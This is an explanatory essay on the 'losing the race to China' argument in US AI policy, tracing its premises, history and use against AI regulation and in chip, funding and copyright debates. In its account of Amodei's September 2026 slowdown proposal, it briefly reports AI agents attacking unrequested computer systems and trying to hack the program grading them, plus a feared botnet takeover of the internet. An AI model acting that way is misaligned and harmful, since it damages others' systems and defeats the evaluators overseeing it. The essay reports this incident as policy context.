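# The "Losing the Race to China" Argument in AI Policy and the Record of Past Technology-Race Warnings

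## What the argument claims and how it began

The "losing the race to China" argument, or race argument for short, is the claim that the United States must adopt or reject a policy because otherwise China will overtake it in artificial intelligence (AI). American executives, investors and officials have made it since about 2017, most often to oppose proposed rules for AI developers, but also to support subsidies and limits on trade with China. David Sacks, a technology investor who served as President Donald Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave a typical version on 8 June 2026. He told Fox Business that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that overregulation could give that lead to China (Moriarty, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026).

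The argument concerns a lead in AI models. A large language model, such as the American GPT and Claude or the Chinese Kimi, is essentially a huge collection of numbers called "weights". During training, an algorithm runs vast amounts of text through the model and adjusts its billions or trillions of weights until it predicts text well, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on private servers. A developer can instead publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight", so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it.

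To build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, a company needs chips, data and talent. The chips are specialised processors, mostly designed by the American firm Nvidia, and many thousands of them must run together in a data centre to train a model. The data are text, code, images and worked examples. The talent is the fairly small number of researchers who know how to get more out of the same chips and data. Chips are the easiest of the three for a government to withhold, because they are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, while data can be copied easily and researchers publish and change jobs. Export controls are important for this reason. They are legal limits on selling a technology to another country, and here they apply mainly to advanced AI chips.

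Much of the argument concerns models more powerful than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Some people in Washington and Silicon Valley expect that the first country to develop such AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals for good.

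### The five premises

Politicians and executives usually give the argument in a sentence or two and leave most of the reasoning unsaid. Written out in full, the case against a proposed AI rule runs like this:

1. The two countries compete for a prize that goes largely to whoever is first.
2. The American lead is small enough to lose.
3. The proposed rule would slow American developers enough to lose it.
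4. China would not slow down too.
5. Losing would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.

Therefore the United States should reject the rule.

Sacks came close to stating the middle three premises together on 17 July 2026. The day before, the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, which beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding, the part of a website that users see. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks said the model was also "at or near the frontier" on other tests (premise 2). He said America was "tying itself in knots" with data-centre bans and a push for federal approval of models before release (premise 3), and that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules" (premise 4). AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports two remarks from September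 2026 that illustrate the other two premises. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that losing the edge to China "would be a national security threat".

The conclusion depends on all five. For example, if the prize does not go mainly to whoever is first, a year in second place is a commercial and military setback that the country can later reverse, and the delay a rule causes is one drawback to weigh against its benefits.

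The argument requires the United States to have a small lead over China. A large lead could absorb some delay, and if China were already ahead, the argument would become one about catching up. In June 2025, Sacks put China three to six months behind, as Alper reported for Reuters. A year later he put the gap at six to nine months and gave the same warning about regulation. Both leads are short, so he is consistent, but his conclusion evidently does not depend much on the number.

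Several people share David Sacks's worry about China but disagree that regulation would make the United States lose its lead. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said in September 2026 that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead" (*Companies warn AI needs to be reined in*, Deseret News, 2026). In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that regulation is the cause. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is good evidence that the lead is small, but poor evidence about what an approval regime would do, because the strongest such proposal in circulation, Anthropic's plan to let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, was five weeks old and had not been adopted. Axios pointed out that American regulators could not have stopped Moonshot's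 release in any case.

How much a rule would shrink the American lead also depends on whether it imposes a fixed delay or slows the pace of research. Suppose American and Chinese developers would otherwise advance at the same speed, with the Americans six months ahead. A safety test that delays every American release by a month would reduce the lead to five months, where it would stay. A rule that makes American research a tenth slower would reduce the lead by a little over a month each year and eliminate it in five years. People who warn that "regulation" will lose the race rarely say which kind of rule they mean.

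If China also slowed down, by agreement or under its own rules, the United States would keep its lead, and the argument would become a case for seeking an agreement. At the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in China, Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI safety while Trump rejected global regulation, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A summit speech is easy to make and is weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories would do. Still, anyone who assumes China would refuse has to explain why the offer is not worth testing.

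The remaining step is to compare the harms, and the result depends largely on how bad the speaker thinks unregulated AI would be. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Trump answered, in the remarks AsiaOne carried, that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". If Trump is right, almost any risk of losing to China outweighs the benefit of a rule, but the comparison is hard if Amodei is right.

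A rule may make losing to China more likely, but it seldom makes it certain. If losing would be ten times as bad as the harm a rule prevents, the rule is still worth having as long as it raises the chance of losing by less than ten percentage points. So even someone who is sure that losing would be terrible needs to estimate how much the rule changes the odds, and that estimate is usually missing.

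### Other versions of the argument

The same fear supports quite different policies because each version of the argument replaces premise 3 with a different claim. The version that calls for public money claims that underinvestment would lose the race. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the American military, used this argument to press for a larger Pentagon AI budget, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history whose author thinks the race story is overstated.

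The export-control version of the argument says the United States would lose the race by selling China the means to catch up. This version supports regulation, since the companies it restrains are American, Nvidia above all. It also doesn't depend on premise 4, because withholding chips is meant to slow China whether or not its government agrees. For example, Chinese companies had been getting as much as a quarter of their computing power from Nvidia chips they rented in other countries, most notably Malaysia. Washington closed that route with a rule in November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Political Wire excerpted in *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026).

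Support for chip controls runs from conservative Republicans to progressive Democrats. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips to China?*, suspects that the stock phrase "national security" hides a plainer aim of protecting America's place at the head of the world economy. Wilkins infers this motive from the wider economic contest between the United States and China. The suspicion still bears on premise 5, because losing market share and losing security are not equally bad, and speakers often don't say which one they fear.

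Nvidia draws the opposite conclusion. It has called the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks has likewise argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have every reason to make its own. For him, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." According to Transformer, the two camps disagree about what counts as winning. Withholding chips from a rival makes sense if AGI is near and the first to build it gains a decisive advantage, while selling them makes sense if the winner is the country whose technology spreads furthest, a process known as diffusion. The second view abandons premise 1 as stated, because being first no longer determines who wins.

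A government can loosen AI rules at home and restrict China at the same time. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made more than 90 recommendations, including looser federal and state rules, more data centres, and exports to approved countries alongside limits on China's access (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026 the president told Asia-Pacific leaders that Washington would resist measures that stifled AI (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Days earlier, his administration had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to chips (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). These policies do not strictly contradict each other, since one frees American developers and the other hampers Chinese ones. But "we must beat China" is a reason to prefer a particular policy only when combined with a claim about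 what that policy would do.

Some people also claim that regulation helps a country win the race. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wrote in 2025, after Congress had come close to barring state AI laws, that the industry's version of the race argument was a "fraud". He accepted that America should want the jobs and power that come from dominating the AI market, but denied that the industry's preferred policy would secure them, as Axios reported. He objected largely to the companies' motives, saying that those he met were racing each other for profit. Autumn Dorsey of the conservative Heritage Foundation explains more of how regulation would help. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) argues that the winner will be the country whose people use AI, that China can order its people to use it, and that Americans will do so only if they trust it. She cites surveys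 in which 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, and in which about three in four respondents would be readier to trust AI if safeguards such as adequate regulation were in place. She opposes preemption, a federal measure that overrides state laws on the same subject, when Congress puts no federal standards in their place. Her argument is weakest in the step from trust to use, because what people tell a pollster about trust is a poor guide to what they will do once a tool is cheap and their colleagues have it.

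Some in Congress also make the reverse argument. In the same week as Sacks's June 2026 warning, lawmakers of both parties said that America risked losing its edge unless it *strengthened* AI safeguards, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). A further variant appeared that September in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), a summary on the website ChinaTechNews. In this version, Chinese progress depends closely on the pace of American progress, so slowing American development would also slow China's. This dependence could arise through distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the dependence is strong, premise 4 fails even without any agreement from Beijing.

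### How the fear began

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. It called for China to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become a world leader in AI by 2030. Leading a field and its industries by a set year is a different aim from building AGI first, but American readers soon took the plan as the start of a contest. Transformer traces the early reaction to defence and technology circles. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and likened the contest to the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that restricting facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

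The argument was still a talking point until the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave it official standing. Congress had set up the commission, which was chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and had many members from the industry. Its final report in 2021 warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared, and that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." The commission also recommended federal spending and chip restrictions, so later officials inherited a policy along with the warning. They also inherited some of the commission's people, including Jason Matheny, one of those whom the magazine WIRED connected with the chip controls of October 2022.

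The commission closed on 1 October 2021. That month, Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, who had run the commission together, founded the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project with the same stated goals. They modeled it on a 1956 Rockefeller study project on Cold War strategy. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, sees this transition as the point when a sporadic talking point became an institution with staff, reports and a place in debates over legislation.

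The strong form of premise 1 came later. According to Transformer, senior figures in the Biden administration grew concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the idea spread in policy circles that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first permanent dominance. Amodei warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. The policy that followed was to hold China back by limiting its access to chips.

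The Trump administration kept the race argument and used it against the previous administration's rules. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to alarm policymakers in Washington. Sacks linked the two events, saying Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same."

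## How the argument is used against AI regulation

Technology companies used the race argument against privacy and antitrust rules years before any American legislature considered a rule for frontier models. Mark Zuckerberg testified in the Senate in April 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, according to Transformer. He also commented on requiring companies to get people's consent before using facial recognition. An Associated Press photographer photographed his notes, which included a reply in case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies."

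Over the next three years that proposal became more serious. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, said that people were worried about the power of American technology companies but also about Chinese ones, which "are not going to be broken up." In September 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, argued in a paper that the antitrust bills then before Congress would endanger national security. One bill would have restricted acquisitions by the American giants but not by their foreign rivals. Another would have made the American companies share data with other companies, including foreign ones. Twelve former senior defence officials then signed a letter making a similar argument. According to the AI Now Institute, Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to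 or funded by large technology companies.

Congress passed none of these bills, but the race argument was not the only obstacle. Senate leaders never brought the most prominent one to a floor vote, and some Democrats feared it would stop platforms from removing hate speech. President Biden had already rejected the argument in his July 2021 order on competition, which said the answer to foreign monopolies was not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". The Federal Trade Commission had also sued to break up Facebook in December 2020. The judge ruled against the agency in November 2025, finding that the company, now called Meta, no longer had a monopoly, partly because it faced competition from the Chinese app TikTok.

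In September 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument against privacy legislation, warning that the proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act could hurt American companies during "a global race with China to lead the world in AI". The full House never voted on the bill. Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker and the bill's best-known opponent in the House, objected that it would override California's stronger privacy law.

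### The Senate hearings and California's SB 1047

Congress turned to AI itself in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American AI companies promote the nation's values and interests. Leach calls the last belief "AI nationalism".

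Only some of the testimony under that heading contains the race argument. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, came close to it when he told senators to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". But when Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake-detection company Deep Media, warned against "the Chinese model approach", he meant that Chinese-style regulation harms the public. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party. Someone could agree with Gupta and Coons and still want strict American rules. Leach gives examples of each theme without counting how often it came up, so we can't tell from the study how common the race argument was in the hearings or whether it changed anyone's mind.

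Leach also noticed a contradiction in how witnesses described AI, as unstoppable yet so fragile that heavy regulation might stall it. The race argument can reconcile these views, since AI could be unstoppable worldwide while any one country could still fall behind. This may be why people so often talk about inevitability and China together.

Not all the industry witnesses opposed rules. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, but Congress did not create one. Before the 2024 election, Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, said his party would not support meaningful AI regulation because it wanted to uphold American technological dominance, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*.

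California came closer to a binding rule with SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most expensive models for catastrophic risks before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

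Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of their use, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He was also under pressure from the bill's opponents, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress, and from many founders and researchers who feared that it would discourage open-weight models. Responsible Statecraft observes that opponents in California relied widely on ordinary economic arguments and that national security arguments work better in Washington. That seems right, since a governor has more reason to worry about losing companies to Texas than to China. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

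### The attempts to override state laws

After California, the industry's main aim in Washington was federal preemption of state AI laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from those laws and warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". A month earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. In May, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race".

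On 22 May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China, as Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The vote is weak evidence of how many members believed this, because the moratorium was one clause of Trump's enormous tax and spending bill, which passed by a single vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had not known the clause was there and would have voted no. When senators voted on the moratorium by itself, on 1 July, they removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors had objected to losing their powers, and state attorneys general, children's groups and musicians to losing particular protections. The race argument did not address most of these objections, because it is about frontier models and the objections were about other matters.

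Trump tried again that November. He wrote on social media that China would easily catch up unless a single federal standard replaced the states' rules, and he asked Congress to put one in the annual defence bill. Congress left it out, and on 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order instead. An order cannot repeal a state law, so this one directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Within about a week, New York's governor signed a new AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

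Abiri, a law professor critical of these efforts, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind them, that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. Some supporters of preemption hold a weaker view. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, has said that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow innovation and "give China an opportunity to surge ahead." A single federal safety law would resolve Kelly's complaint. The 2025 moratorium would have removed the state rules without replacing them with a federal one, so justifying it required the stronger belief Abiri describes.

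### Campaign money

Meta has spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, according to Responsible Statecraft, and the group has paid for advertisements calling AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The group began in 2020 by opposing antitrust bills, so only part of that money was spent on AI. In 2025 it ran Facebook and television advertisements saying that the United States was in an AI race with China and had to protect its "competitive edge".

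The industry then moved from advertising to elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, a type of committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that it raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs, one to shape AI policy in California and the other to support candidates for state office.

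Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer concluded after the vote that the industry's groups had done poorly and groups favouring AI safety had done well, but that AI had decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. The result is weak evidence that voters rejected the race argument, because most of them were voting about something else. It does suggest that $100 million was not enough to make supporting AI regulation a losing position for a candidate.

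### The September 2026 call to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies asked to go more slowly, and the president answered them with the race argument.

Calls to slow AI development had been building for months. In early June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and a colleague, Marina Favaro, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Quartz (2026) reported that Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Also in June, Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the measures Anthropic had been backing, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, were "not enough". In early September, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no laboratory had solved monitoring and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) well enough to keep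 scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they shared a safety standard, according to Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026). That week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over its handling of the risks, also went public with his fears.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for his proposal. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was his alarm at an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm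 could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models were worth studying, and an extra year or two of such study could greatly reduce the risk. He did not propose to stop training models. His plan had three steps:

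1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
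3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He thought the steps could happen out of order, and expected some to be much harder than others.

Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. In *2028* (2026), published in May, his company Anthropic had called it "essential" for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. So his later essay accepts that losing the lead would be dangerous but disputes that his plan would lose it. A coordinated slowdown, he wrote, could give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Companies that slow down together keep their positions relative to one another. But the plan is vulnerable to the race argument because, if American companies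 slow down under step 2 and China has not agreed to step 3, the US lead shrinks unless something else holds China back.

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the call. Altman said the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. In a television interview, Coxon hoped that people in China who saw the same problems would agree to a "mutual slowing".

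When a reporter asked Trump on 13 September whether the AI industry should slow down or be regulated, he replied that the United States was leading China in AI and that "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He acknowledged that "we can put guardrails" but named none, the Associated Press reported. The next day he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the warnings "a hoax". He wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart" president.

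Trump argued both that the dangers of AI are a hoax and that slowing down would shrink the US lead over China. These are separate arguments. If the dangers are a hoax, slowing down is pointless regardless of China. The race argument matters only to someone who thinks the dangers might be real, and Trump gave that person no estimate of how much of the lead the US would lose under Amodei's plan. Supporters in the press still agreed with him. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, said the president had "rightly declared" that whoever wins AI wins.

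David Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. He told the AI leaders that they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence, and wrote that if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, "I support your decision to be responsible." This is hard to reconcile with his warnings about regulation, because a voluntary slowdown by the leading American companies would give China as much time to catch up as a compulsory one of the same length.

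Some critics of the industry also disliked the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting AI companies police themselves, especially when Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public. The objection applies best to step 2, under which the companies would set the limits, whereas under step 1 Amodei wanted governments to compel the others. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted, not shown, that a Chinese lead would be dangerous.

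House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted industry leaders to come to "one big meeting". House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted immediate action to slow AI development and complained that Republican leaders were sending members home for the last part of the month. Neither said what a law should contain. Cruz said of AI weapons, "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots," but he was also working on a bipartisan bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks (Phillips, 2026, *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*).

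No law followed that autumn, but Anthropic acted on the one part of the plan that needed nobody's permission. In October, it gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the kind of access Amodei had described.

The administration was willing to restrict an AI company despite its fear of China. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. As Garekar points out, it used export-control law because Congress had passed no law on AI safety. That same month, Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether to submit their new models for government review.

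### How much the argument changes

People who lobby in Washington tend to think the argument works. Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their position when he brings up China, and start saying "we need to beat the Chinese". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in the capital: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Andreessen has money at stake and reason to believe he is persuasive, but Sacks, who is a critic of the race story, reports much the same thing.

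The fullest research on where the rhetoric comes from is *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, on which Transformer's history draws. They trace how the technology industry used the race story to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion, from another work, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This kind of research can establish who told the story and what they wanted, but not that a bill would have passed if nobody had mentioned China. Establishing that would require a comparison with similar bills whose opponents didn't mention China, many of which also fail.

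Most bills in Congress fail, and in the federal episodes above, the side that needed Congress to pass something lost every time, whether or not it invoked China. Opponents of the antitrust and privacy bills invoked China and won, but so did supporters of the moratorium and of preemption in the defence bill, and they lost. The argument is probably weaker than its users and critics believe, since it could not get either measure through a Congress that Republicans controlled. It seems to work mainly as an additional reason not to pass a bill.

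State governments regulate AI more readily than the federal government, so they provide a better test of whether the argument prevents regulation. Its record there is mixed. The strongest evidence for its influence is SB 1047, which California's legislature passed and the governor vetoed, but he gave reasons other than competition with China. SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law after the industry had spent more than a year warning about China. Both were milder than SB 1047. The lobbying may have weakened them, but their sponsors had also learned from the veto what the governors would sign.

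Voters seem less receptive to this argument than Andreessen's policymakers. In a Gallup poll conducted in spring 2025 for Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, and 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. The poll offered a choice between safety and speed, so it does not measure how many would switch sides if told that China would gain from the delay. To measure that, a pollster would have to describe the same rule to two randomly chosen groups and mention China to only one.

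## How the argument is used to seek money, copyright exemptions and chip rules

People who want something from the government cite China as readily as people who want to avoid regulation. Companies and official commissions have used the race argument to ask for military contracts, research money, electricity and free use of copyrighted text. They have also used it to ask for opposite rules on chips.

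### Military and research money

Alongside its 2021 warning, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called for a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, according to Transformer, and for federal AI research money outside defence to double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew more slowly, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

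Palantir and Scale AI, two of the companies pressing for more money, were already selling to the Pentagon. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said that either America would own AI or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that brought new technology into its forces fastest would win. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post headed "America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan. Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Transformer puts Palantir's contracts at up to $10 billion. Both figures are ceilings, and the $10 billion matches an Army agreement of August 2025 that merged 75 existing contracts and doesn't oblige the Army to spend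 the full sum.

Wang's comparison can hold only for government money. *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), a Phenomenal World essay critical of both governments, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were spending $320 billion in 2025, mostly on AI infrastructure, while expected AI spending in all of China was $98 billion. A Pentagon budget of $1.8 billion is too small to have much effect on which country has the best models, but it could affect how soon soldiers use them, which was Wang's subject.

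In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority for supplies. The commission named no sum and offered little evidence that China had such a programme. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir.

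According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch."

### OpenAI's requests to the White House

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. According to Transformer, OpenAI's response of 13 March mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. OpenAI asked for relief from state laws, faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and the freedom to train on copyrighted work. It wrote that, with the right policies, American AI would "prevail over CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party).

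American law lets people copy protected work without permission when the use is "fair", which courts decide case by case. Authors and newspapers were suing OpenAI, arguing that training a model on their work is not fair use. OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies had no fair-use access, "the race for AI is effectively over." The AI Now Institute cites this as an example of a company presenting a commercial dispute as an urgent matter of national security.

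OpenAI did not show that losing the fair-use dispute would end the United States' lead. A developer that loses a fair-use case can still buy licences, as OpenAI had already done with several news publishers. This would take money and time, but the developer would lose access only to works whose owners refuse to sell or can't be found. To support its argument, OpenAI would have had to compare the price of licences with what it spends on computing, and it didn't. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require developers to respect intellectual property in training, though an American novelist would have a hard time enforcing that. The Action Plan of July 2025 left copyright out, but at its launch Trump said that paying for every article a model reads was "not doable" and that China wasn't doing it.

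The request about energy has better evidence behind it. In a further letter that October, OpenAI pointed out that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. Most of that Chinese power serves factories and homes, and Phenomenal World describes many new Chinese data centres as under-used, but electricity does limit how fast American companies can build. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power to beat China. He then started an investment fund that buys into chips, energy and data centres. OpenAI presents itself as the national champion, but according to the AI Now Institute it had also threatened to move its business abroad if Washington did not support it enough.

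### Chip rules since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence to sell China chips above set limits on computing speed and on the speed of data exchange with other chips. The rule also covered the machines that make advanced chips. Officials cited weapons and surveillance, but Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason three weeks earlier at a conference of Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. Sullivan said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

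According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rules since then have aimed to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get to build and run frontier models (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules. Nvidia responded to the first limits with slower chips that stayed just under them, and BIS tightened the limits a year later. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered some model weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

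When the White House collected advice for the Action Plan in March 2025, no large technology company dared to propose selling leading American AI hardware to China, according to Phenomenal World. Four months later, Trump allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20 there. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with Biden's limits, but Trump's officials had blocked it that spring. Jensen Huang had lobbied Trump in person, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then told CNBC that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack." Chinese officials were offended and told companies not to buy the chip. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

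Trump went further in January 2026 and approved sales of the H200, a stronger chip one generation behind Nvidia's best, the Blackwell line. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By then Beijing was preparing to let its leading AI companies buy a limited number, possibly under 200,000 in all, if each explained how many it wanted and why (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026).

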